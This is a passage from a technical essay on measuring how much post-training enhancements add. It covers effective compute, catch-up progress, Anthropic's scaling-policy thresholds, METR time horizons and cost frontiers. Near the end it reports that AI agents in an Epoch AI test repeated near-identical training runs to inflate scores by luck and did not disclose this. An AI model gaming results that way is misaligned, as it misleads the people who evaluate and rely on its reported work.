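At 1%, the correction is far smaller than the other errors, but at 100% it halves every gain, so a technique with an ordinary gain of 2x is no better than spending the same compute on more pretraining. In general, the net gain falls below 1 when s exceeds G − 1. If the plain model also had substantial post-training, the compute used for it should be added to C' in the same way.

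Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models they studied had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the non-reasoning models. If so, the 9x gain on GPQA Diamond is still at least 7.5x after accounting for the extra compute. This correction is small compared with a range of 1x to 100x.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a similar example in dollars. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, say $200 million and $2 million. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance. The ordinary gain is 10x and post-training is now 10% of pretraining, so the net gain is about 9x. That percentage rose tenfold because spending on pretraining fell, while spending on post-training stayed the same.

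The share is different when measured in money rather than FLOP, however. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers to grade, which uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining does. In a comparison of companies' research and training budgets, Epoch AI assumed that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints, each FLOP of reinforcement learning costs twice as much. Reinforcement learning that uses 20% as many FLOP as pretraining then costs 40% as much, which lowers a gain of 10x to 7.1x. The report should state whether it measures the share in FLOP or money.

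### How large the share has become

Epoch AI quotes an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, if reasoning post-training used 1% as much compute as pretraining in September 2024, it would have used as much as pretraining by May 2025. Yet in June 2025 SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining, so either the share started well below 1% or it grew more slowly. Such growth could not have lasted long, because once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase requires more than five times the total compute.

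The clearest public case of a high share is Cursor, which makes a programming tool. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that its coding model Composer 1.5 used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the base model. The company had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base, so the share was probably above 5% before and above 100% afterwards. Composer's net gain is therefore less than half its ordinary gain. Digital Applied presents this as typical of frontier laboratories, but a specialised coding model is weak evidence for that, since a company can use a lot of compute on reinforcement learning for one kind of task without doing a very large pretraining run.

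For the largest developers, the available compute figures are totals. Anthropic says that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic that this includes post-training. With a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, pretraining compute would be about 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP if post-training used 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP if it used an equal amount. An analyst who used the total as pretraining compute would unknowingly calculate the net gain. Until developers publish separate figures for the two stages, it is best to calculate the net gain for several ratios of post-training to pretraining compute and show whether the conclusion changes.

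### Varying both stages in one family

Shen and colleagues avoided most of these uncertainties by training all their models themselves. In their July 2026 study of chess-playing language models, they pretrained each model on human games, fine-tuned it on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the model only if every move was correct. They repeated the later stages from many pretraining checkpoints at four model sizes, 36 combinations in all, so they could measure what each stage added for a known amount of compute.

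Pretraining loss predicted performance after reinforcement learning very well. The rank correlation was 0.93 at a small amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at a large one, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. Their formula for the share of puzzles solved is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀C_RL − log₁₀C_ref),

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute used for reinforcement learning and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The function g is the number of points that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds. It was larger for models that had seen more pretraining tokens, so the same post-training was worth more points on a better-trained base. If commercial models behave similarly, a gain measured on GPT-4o may not apply to a base model with much more pretraining.

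The experiment also shows how to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute that went to reinforcement learning in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In the fitted formula, the best share rose from about 20% of the total for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. These shares equal 25% and 39% of pretraining compute, so after counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, a gain of 10x would be a net gain of 8x for the smaller model and 7.2x for the larger. Starting reinforcement learning early from a weak model gave poor results, even though it left more compute for that stage.

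Reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt. But when models had sixteen attempts and only one had to succeed, it hardly improved the larger models and made some slightly worse. More pretraining was often the better use of compute on that measure. The same models could therefore show a large compute-equivalent gain with one attempt and a gain of about 1x with sixteen.

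Shen and colleagues looked at individual moves to find out why. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also made wrong moves more likely. More attempts don't help much if the model has become more likely to repeat the same mistake.

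The specific numbers should not be applied to commercial models, because chess answers can be checked exactly and require no general knowledge, the models had a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and the largest had about a billion parameters. The general pattern has some support outside chess. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model mainly on mathematical text, then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Again, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss had better final scores, and those with longer pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning.

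The same design would give a net gain without requiring researchers to guess which models to pair or how much undisclosed compute was used. Researchers would find the best score at each total compute budget with and without reinforcement learning, then compare the budgets that reach the same score. A large developer already has the models to do this, and could add the token budget as a third variable to measure how much of the gain comes from longer reasoning.

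## Deciding whether the gain can be multiplied into effective compute

Forecasters often want to include a compute-equivalent gain in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods that need a third of the compute an older recipe needed for the same result. Measured against the older recipe, the model has 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. A post-training enhancement with a gain of 5 looks like another factor, and multiplying by it would raise effective compute to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

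Effective compute appeals to forecasters because it puts bigger budgets, better pretraining and better post-training on one scale, so they can multiply the yearly growth rates and extend a single trend. Whether the total is meaningful depends on how each gain was measured.

### What the product assumes

Let P(C) be the score of plain models trained with an older recipe. Suppose a better recipe shifts this curve sideways by a constant factor A, so that the new plain models score P(A·C). An enhancement with a gain of G makes any plain model perform like one with G times the compute, so the new models with the enhancement score P(A·G·C). The combined gain is A·G, and on a logarithmic axis the two shifts add:

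log₁₀E = log₁₀C + log₁₀A + log₁₀G,

where E is effective compute. This derivation rests on four assumptions:

- A and G refer to the same measure of performance, because the same function P appears in both steps.
- Neither factor changes with scale, which InstructGPT's 3,900x also assumed. If the gain depends on how strong the plain model is, the total becomes A·C·G(A·C), and the analyst needs the gain at the model's present effective compute, which may be far from the scale where somebody first measured it.
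- Neither factor already contains part of the other.
- The gain is general. A gain of 5 on one test supports a claim about effective compute on that test only.

Generality is a matter of degree even for whole models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version of the index. A single overall score doesn't show such differences, and the gains from most enhancements are much more uneven across tasks than those from a new model.

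### Gains that remove the same errors

Two techniques that each have a gain of 10 can have a combined gain much lower than 100. Suppose a model without either technique gets 40 out of 100 questions wrong, and every tenfold increase in pretraining compute halves the number of errors. Each technique corrects 20 of the 40 errors, so each has a gain of 10. If both correct the same 20, then 20 errors remain and the combined gain is still 10. If they share 15 corrections, 15 errors remain and the combined gain is 10^(log₂(40/15)), or about 26.

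The product of 100 is right only if the two techniques share 10 corrections, because each then removes half of the errors that the other leaves. If they share only 5, the combined gain is 1,000, so multiplying can also underestimate the combined gain. Overlap seems more likely when two techniques address the same weakness, as a calculator and extra training on arithmetic do. The gains from techniques that work in different ways may multiply quite well. On Llama, retrieval and voting together gave 8.1x, slightly more than the 7.5x product of their separate gains.

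The same problem arises between pretraining and post-training, since better pretraining data may correct errors that fine-tuning used to correct. The safest remedy is to measure both together. The analyst finds the compute C' at which the old plain models would match a new model with the enhancement, and calculates the joint gain J = C'/C. Effective compute is then J·C, so the analyst doesn't need to multiply separate gains. The enhancement's own contribution on the new models is J/A. In the example with 15 shared corrections, that is 2.6x, although the same technique gained 10x on the old models.

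### Equal loss and equal scores

Researchers often measure pretraining efficiency at equal loss, meaning equal error in predicting text, and post-training gains at equal benchmark scores. Many post-training enhancements leave the loss unchanged. Giving a model a search engine does not make the underlying model better at predicting the next word of a web page, and a majority vote over several answers has no loss to measure. The gain from such techniques may be 10 at equal scores but is 1 or undefined at equal loss.

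Let A_L be a recipe's gain at equal loss and A_B its gain at equal benchmark score. A benchmark gain G should be multiplied by A_B. A_L and A_B would be the same if models with equal loss always had equal scores, whatever the recipe. That may be roughly true of a new architecture trained on the same data, but it can fail when the data improves. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that companies would not spend billions of dollars a year on expert-written data if it did not improve their models, and that the improvement probably shows up in benchmarks and applications but not in text prediction.

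Byrnes's example is nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this reduction could be 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering optimisations and 8x from better data. These are guesses that multiply to the right total, and Byrnes did not test them separately. But if the 8x is about right and none of it appears in the loss, a forecaster who uses A_L will miss a factor of 8 on tasks like these.

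Multiplying A_B by G can also overstate the total gain. If the new pretraining data include practice at answering questions, A_B rises, but later fine-tuning adds less. A forecaster who takes A_B from the new base models and G from the old ones counts the benefit of that practice twice. The joint gain J avoids this error too, because it compares the finished model with the old baseline on one test.

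### One improvement in two factors

Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five kinds: changes to the core learning algorithm, methods that make long inputs practical, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and a group that includes training on human feedback, reasoning and tools. Byrnes considers the last group important but not really quantifiable as efficiency. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction to the balance of model size and data, Byrnes estimates that the total efficiency gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 is probably less than 10x, or about 30% a year.

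That is far below the usual estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by about 4x a year. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, suspects that part of this figure is double counting. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers the rate to 40%. Its engineers then restore the 60%. This is a real 1.5x improvement, but an outsider who estimates training compute from the number of chips and a constant 60% has already included it, so also calling it algorithmic progress counts it twice. For effective compute as defined here, a gain in how many operations the chips perform should be counted only in physical compute.

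Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is harder to convert into effective compute. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. This is an efficiency gain of more than 30x only if the compute used to train the larger model is excluded. Ho points out that effective compute partly stops working as a measure in such cases. A developer whose largest training run took 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reach the same capability with less compute, but cannot use it to get higher capability from another 10^25 FLOP. The gain therefore applies to reproducing an existing model, but a forecast of the most capable model should leave it out.

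### How Aschenbrenner and Anthropic have counted post-training

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) relies on counting orders of magnitude (OOMs). In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about 0.5 OOMs a year. By this count, effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he expected it to rise by another 3 to 6, probably about 5, by the end of 2027.

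He treats post-training separately and calls it "unhobbling", a term that covers human feedback, chain of thought, scaffolds, tools and longer inputs. He leaves it out of his chart of effective compute and says it is hard to put on the same scale. He still quotes multipliers for it: more than 10x for chain of thought on mathematics and reasoning, more than 100x for human feedback as judged by raters, and the 5x to 30x from the 2023 survey. He concludes that these gains are at least roughly as large as those from compute and from algorithms.

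Leaving unhobbling off the chart was the right decision, because the multipliers come from different tests and nobody had measured them together. His best evidence that unhobbling matters is a comparison of success rates rather than a multiplier. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, the released version 20%, and the version with better post-training, tools and scaffolding nearly 40%. The improvement is large, and seeing it doesn't require an estimate of what a bigger base model would have scored. The claim that the three sources are similar in size is weaker, because it compares gains on selected tests with gains that are supposed to hold generally.

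Anthropic has changed its approach several times. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training a model would have taken without improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning. This definition includes part of post-training, but the policy's example of how to track effective compute was loss on a test set, which would miss much of what fine-tuning adds and everything that tools add.

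In the October 2024 version, Anthropic limited the definition of effective compute to pretrained models. A K-fold increase meant an improvement on relevant tasks, such as coding and science, equal to what K times the training compute would have produced. Anthropic had no metric for other enhancements, so it covered them with a time interval. However, in the same document it included post-training growth when it defined a dramatic acceleration of AI research. It multiplied yearly growth of 4.2x in compute, 2.8x in algorithmic efficiency and 3x in post-training to get 35x. It then set the threshold at two years of such progress in one year, or 35², which it rounded to 1,000x. Anthropic kept this threshold in the May 2025 version.

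The threshold is very sensitive to the post-training factor, because any error in that factor is squared along with the yearly rate. Without the 3x, the yearly rate would be about 12x and the threshold about 140x. With 10x in place of 3x, the threshold would be nearly 14,000x. Anthropic did not name the tests behind its informal 3x. The 2.8x came from an Epoch AI study of pretraining, so the product also mixes two measures of performance.

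When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it described the threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April, it clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.4, from July, still illustrates the idea by multiplying gains together. If a year normally brings 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms, the "effective scaleup" is 9x, and doubling the rate of progress would mean something like 81x. The example has no separate factor for post-training, and the threshold no longer depends on one. Anthropic now needs a reliable measure of overall capability instead, but it can apply such a measure to finished models without deciding how much each stage of training contributed.

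### From 3x a year to 60x

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ widely, partly because they include different things. Epoch AI's best-known estimate, from 2024, is that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out post-training.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) estimates, from models from 2023 to 2025, that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by 16x to 60x a year. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any model before them, to show how fast the required compute fell. The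 median across levels was 16x a year. A weighted mean, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57x, rounded to 60x.

The higher figure depends heavily on one level, an index score of 45, where the line implies that the required compute falls 30,000-fold a year. The first model on that line is xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute. Scher notes that the slope is still very steep without Grok 3. But leaving out the whole level lowers the weighted mean from 57x to about 25x. The three lines that cover more than two years give rates between 9x and 16x, and these seem the best guide to a lasting rate.

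Factors other than faster progress in pretraining could explain the remaining difference from 2.8x. Scher's figure also includes post-training and, deliberately, distillation. For reasoning models, it uses the score at the highest effort setting without counting the extra inference compute. The compute figures mostly cover pretraining alone. If the move to reasoning models was a single gain of 10x, as Ho and Berg estimated for some benchmarks, it adds a factor of 2.5 a year over the two and a half years the line covers. Combined with 2.8x from pretraining, that gives 7x a year. Distillation, better data and everything else would then need to add only 1.3x to 2.3x a year to reach 9x to 16x.

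Such a step looks like a faster annual rate when the line is short, and three of Scher's lines cover only about eight months. If the first model on an 8.5-month line is not a reasoning model and the last one is, a single gain of 10x looks like 26x a year. With another 2.8x a year from pretraining, the apparent rate is 73x a year. That rate would not continue the following year, because the 10x gain happens only once.

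This can't be the whole explanation. To check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and beat it when allowed to reason. But the two base models were already very close in capability, so the roughly tenfold saving, equivalent to about 40x a year, came before any reasoning training. Better data could account for much of it, possibly including text written by larger models. This is only one pair, and Scher chose it partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time. The newer model also wrote many more tokens on the tests, which made it more expensive to run and offset some of the saving in training.

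Scher calls this quantity catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability level falls, and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier. For a regulator concerned with catch-up, the difference between the estimates is large. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, then a year later 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough at 2.8x a year, and 1.7 × 10^23 at 60x. Distillation belongs in an estimate of catch-up progress, since anyone trying to catch up can use it. The 60x estimate does not imply that a developer at the frontier gets 60 times more effective compute each year.

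Scher's best guess for catch-up, after allowing for other evidence, is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Ho estimates that software progress, which covers data as well as algorithms, is about 10x a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Both intervals include Epoch AI's older figure. Ho acknowledges that too few developers publish their post-training compute to fit a trend to that stage alone. Some statistical estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower one of these estimates by a factor of up to nine.

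The broader figures already include post-training, so multiplying them by a separate post-training factor counts the same improvements twice. With compute growing 4.2x a year, Ho's 10x gives 42x annual growth in effective compute, close to Anthropic's 35x from three separate factors. Multiplying the 42x by Anthropic's 3x for post-training would give 126x.

### What forecasting models do with the figure

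The choice matters most in models of a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software and so become better at improving it. As Ho describes these models, the central quantity is the return to research, r, where doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates without any more hardware if r is greater than 1, and the loop fades out if r is less than 1. Published estimates of r vary, with some above 1 and others below.

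Ho observes that some of these estimates use the older rate of 3x a year, which covers pretraining only. Replacing it with 10x raises r and makes an explosion look more likely. If research effort doubles every T years and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the definition of r gives r = T·log₂g. Moving from 3x to 10x therefore multiplies r by log 10/log 3, or about 2.1. This is less than the several-fold increase Ho expects, but enough to move an estimate of 0.6 above 1.

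A second correction goes the other way. Gains that grow with scale can look like progress over time, but according to Ho, existing models of the explosion assume that all measured progress comes from research, or from research together with the compute used for experiments. The product A·C still describes the past correctly. But if training compute stopped growing, A would grow more slowly, and a model that treats A and C as independent would not show this. Ho concludes that these corrections make an explosion somewhat less likely but do not rule it out. Progress that comes from better data, such as new environments for reinforcement learning, may depend less on larger training runs.

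A single post-training change, such as the move to reasoning models, raises the measured growth rate in the years when it spreads, so an estimate of r based on those years includes the change as part of the normal return to research. One such change is weak evidence about what the next doubling of research effort will bring. A forecaster can instead add it as a one-time increase in effective compute, on the tasks where someone has measured it, and estimate the yearly rate from the remaining improvements.

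## Other ways to report what an enhancement adds

Calculating effective compute requires a compute-equivalent gain, but many other questions about an enhancement can be answered without one. A company choosing a scaffold wants to know how much a correct answer will cost, and a safety evaluator may want to know how long a task the enhanced system can finish. These questions can be answered more directly in other units, most of which can be used even when nobody knows how much compute a model took to train.

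### Points, errors and odds

The simplest measure is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's scores on one test with and without the enhancement. It requires only those two scores and is defined even when CEG is not, for instance when scores without the enhancement fall as compute increases. Its weakness is that equal differences in score can represent unequal improvements, which is the problem CEG was meant to solve.

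Two other units use the same pair of scores. If accuracy rises from p to p*, then

share of errors removed = (p* − p)/(1 − p)

change in log-odds = ln[p*/(1 − p*)] − ln[p/(1 − p)].

The odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so an accuracy of 75% means odds of 3.

| Accuracy | Points | Errors removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 0.69 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
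| 5% to 10% | 5 | 5.3% | 0.75 |

In percentage points, going from 60% to 75% is three times as large an improvement as going from 90% to 95%, but it is smaller in log-odds and in the share of errors removed. The bottom row shows how those two units differ. Log-odds are symmetric between right and wrong answers, so raising a success rate from 5% to 10% counts as much as cutting an error rate from 10% to 5%. The share of errors removed suits work where people must find and correct the mistakes. Log-odds are better when rare successes matter, as in a search for software vulnerabilities, but they are undefined at 0% and 100%.

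Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, use a form of error reduction to score AI agents on 45 research tasks. They measure what share of the gap an agent closes between a working baseline and the best possible score. On one task the baseline solves 11% of problems, so an agent that reaches 74% closes 71% of the gap. This lets them average scores across tasks that use different metrics. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closes 29.7% of the gap on average.

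The share of error that an enhancement removes depends on what counts as the best possible score. No model can predict text with zero error, so a share measured against zero loss will look small even for an excellent method. Faulty test questions have the same effect. If 4% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, going from 90% to 95% removes half of all errors but 83% of the errors that a model could avoid.

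Log-odds are the closest of these units to CEG. If plain models' scores follow a sigmoid in log₁₀ compute, from 0 to 100% with steepness k, the change in log-odds equals k·log₁₀CEG. An analyst with too few plain models to estimate k can still report the change in log-odds.

None of these conversions reduces noise. On a test with 200 questions, the standard error of the change in log-odds is about 0.22 for the improvement from 60% to 75% and 0.40 for the one from 90% to 95%, if the errors are independent, so the data can't show which improvement is larger. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) compared seven methods for automatically improving agents' prompts, skills and memories on six models. The typical margin between methods was a few percentage points, smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method.

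### Index points

A change in log-odds applies to one test. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, puts results from many questions on one scale. Each test-taker m has an ability θ_m, and each question i has a difficulty b_i and a slope a_i:

P(correct) = σ(a_i·(θ_m − b_i)),

where σ is the sigmoid function. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and the slope sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. Abilities and difficulties come from a single fit, so two test-takers who answered different questions can still be compared, provided that other results link the questions. Only differences in ability carry information, because adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged.

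*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. A model with capability C_m has an expected score of σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)) on a benchmark with difficulty D_b and slope α_b. To score an enhancement, an analyst would run the plain and enhanced systems on several benchmarks in the index, keep the published difficulties and slopes fixed, find the capability that best fits each system's scores, and subtract. On a single benchmark this reduces to

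gain in index points = (change in log-odds)/α_b.

Suppose one benchmark has a slope of 0.1 per index point and another has a slope of 0.2. Going from 60% to 75% on the first corresponds to a gain of 6.9 index points, and going from 90% to 95% on the second corresponds to 3.7. The ranking reverses again because the calculation now accounts for how quickly scores on each benchmark rise with capability.

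Index points are useful for commercial models because they can be calculated without knowing a model's training compute. On Anthropic's internal index, for example, o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o. Converting that difference into a compute-equivalent gain of 12x or 35x required a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute. The index can also place an enhanced system above every plain model, if some of its benchmarks are hard enough to tell strong systems apart.

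The method assumes that one number describes a system's capability, but many enhancements violate this assumption. A calculator might add 20 points on an arithmetic benchmark and nothing elsewhere, so the fitted gain would depend on how many arithmetic benchmarks the analyst included. It is best to also calculate the gain from each benchmark separately, and to report an overall figure only if these separate gains roughly agree.

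Small differences also depend on when the index was calculated. It put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 points in September 2026, but Stewart reports 166 in October. The model had not changed, so new results or a new fit presumably moved the estimate. The plain and enhanced scores should therefore come from the same version of the index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes an "OpenAI ECI" among its measures of research output, and a point on that scale may not equal a point on Epoch AI's.

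### The length of task a system can finish

Task length is easier to understand than an index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR pays experts to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve of success against task length, which can be written as

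P(success) = σ(β·(log₂h − log₂t)),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. An enhancement that raises the horizon from h to h* has a gain of h*/h. The calculation needs no larger plain model and no training compute, and horizons have no upper limit as accuracy does. It does need a large set of tasks with known human times.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

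In February, METR (2026) also compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same models in METR's default scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe gets suggestions from an advisor before each action. Neither product did better than the defaults. This is some evidence against large gains from switching between good scaffolds, but it doesn't measure what a scaffold adds to a bare model, which can't attempt most of these tasks. METR also chooses a scaffold for each model using a small set of practice tasks, so its published horizons already include some enhancement.

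The measured gain also depends on the chosen success rate. With the curve above, the 80% horizon is h·2^(−1.39/β). Suppose an enhancement makes a model more consistent, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9, but leaves the 50% horizon at two hours. The 80% horizon still rises from 24 to 41 minutes, a gain of 1.7x.

Errors in the human times affect a single horizon much more than a ratio of two horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error moved the plain and enhanced horizons by the same factor, it would cancel in h*/h.

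Errors at the top of the scale don't cancel. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used before November. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Analysis choices also matter more when models solve most of the tasks. METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than earlier models'. The correction lowered some horizons by up to 20%.

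METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with automatic grading, and horizons on other work can be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from capability index scores with those OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. A scaffold that doubles a model's horizon on METR's tasks may therefore increase it by a larger or smaller factor on work in a real company.

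### Months of ordinary progress

An improvement can also be reported as the time that ordinary progress would take to bring it about. If a newer plain model has already matched the enhanced score, the analyst can look up the two release dates and subtract. Otherwise the figure has to come from a trend. With horizons that double every T months,

months of progress = T·log₂(h*/h).

Measuring an enhancement in months of progress suits questions about how long a safety margin will last. Stewart reports that the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. An enhancement worth six months would bring such a model close to the best closed models, unless users of the closed models had the enhancement too.

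The answer depends heavily on which trend is used. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since GPT-2. A scaffold that doubled a model's horizon would be worth about 6.4 months at that rate, but only 3.6 months at the rate reported in November.

The recent trend may also come from AI speeding up its own development. METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

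Progress is also uneven. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. At 196 days per doubling, that step equals eight months of progress. Across Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6, it could equal anything from half a month to two years. A report that gives gains in months should state which trend it uses, the dates the trend covers and the error in the underlying scores.

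Ordinary progress includes better post-training as well as more pretraining, so a gain measured in months of progress can't be converted into CEG without separating the two. A policymaker who only wants to know when a capability will become common doesn't need this conversion.

### Cost at a given score

Unlike the units described so far, an accuracy-cost frontier includes the cost of running the enhancement. The analyst plots each system's score against its average cost per task and keeps the systems that no cheaper system matches. An enhancement is useful at a given budget if it raises the best score available for that money.

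Suppose a plain model scores 50% at one cent per question, and 60% at ten cents when the final answer is chosen by a vote over ten of its answers. An enhanced version scores 60% at four cents. The enhancement reduces the cost of a 60% score by a factor of 2.5, but the plain model is still the better choice for someone satisfied with 50%. A fair comparison requires testing the plain model at higher spending too, because testing only its single answers would not show what it costs to reach 60%.

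This method works for commercial models whose training compute is secret, because users can see what they pay. It fails when the plain model can't reach the target score at any price. Prices also change and include the seller's profit margin, so the report should give token counts as well. Using the exchange rate between inference and training compute avoids prices but requires the compute figures.

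Prucs and colleagues plotted a frontier of accuracy against FLOP per question for open models. Mixture-of-experts models did best. They also calculated an efficiency score for each model by dividing its average accuracy by the logarithm of its FLOP. This score is a poor summary because, unlike the frontier, it can rank models differently when the unit of compute changes. A model with 50% accuracy at 10^14 FLOP gets 50/14, or 3.6, and one with 60% accuracy at 10^16 FLOP gets 60/16, or 3.8. If compute is measured in trillions of FLOP, the first model gets 50/2, or 25, and the second gets 60/4, or 15, which reverses their order.

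METR (2026) has proposed a measure that compares agents with human experts. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and the experts achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

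In six long runs, the agents had expenditure horizons from $0 to about $3,000. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made real improvements, but the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

An analyst could also measure an enhancement by comparing one model's expenditure horizon with and without it, but this might miss savings. METR thinks a better scaffold would make experiments much less expensive, but expects the horizon to change only slightly because the agents soon stop finding improvements. Comparing costs directly would show the saving. The horizon is also undefined once an agent is better value than people at every budget.

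### The share of a known method's gain

Another approach compares a new technique with one that already works:

share of the reference gain = (new score − baseline)/(reference score − baseline).

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a post-training technique. The reference was a method published by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

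On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training time the part of the improvement achieved within the rules was worth only 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it easier to get a better score by luck, and neither properly disclosed this.

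This unit requires only three scores and no family of larger models. It works well for judging a new technique when the reference is well known and everyone starts from the same base model. However, it doesn't measure how large the reference gain was, and the ratio is unstable when that gain is small. If the reference adds four points and the measured difference has a standard error of one point, a useless technique will appear to achieve at least 25% of the gain about one time in six. The ratio also depends on the budget, as the fall from 35% to 15% shows, so the reference should get the same compute and training time as the new technique.

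### Coverage over many attempts

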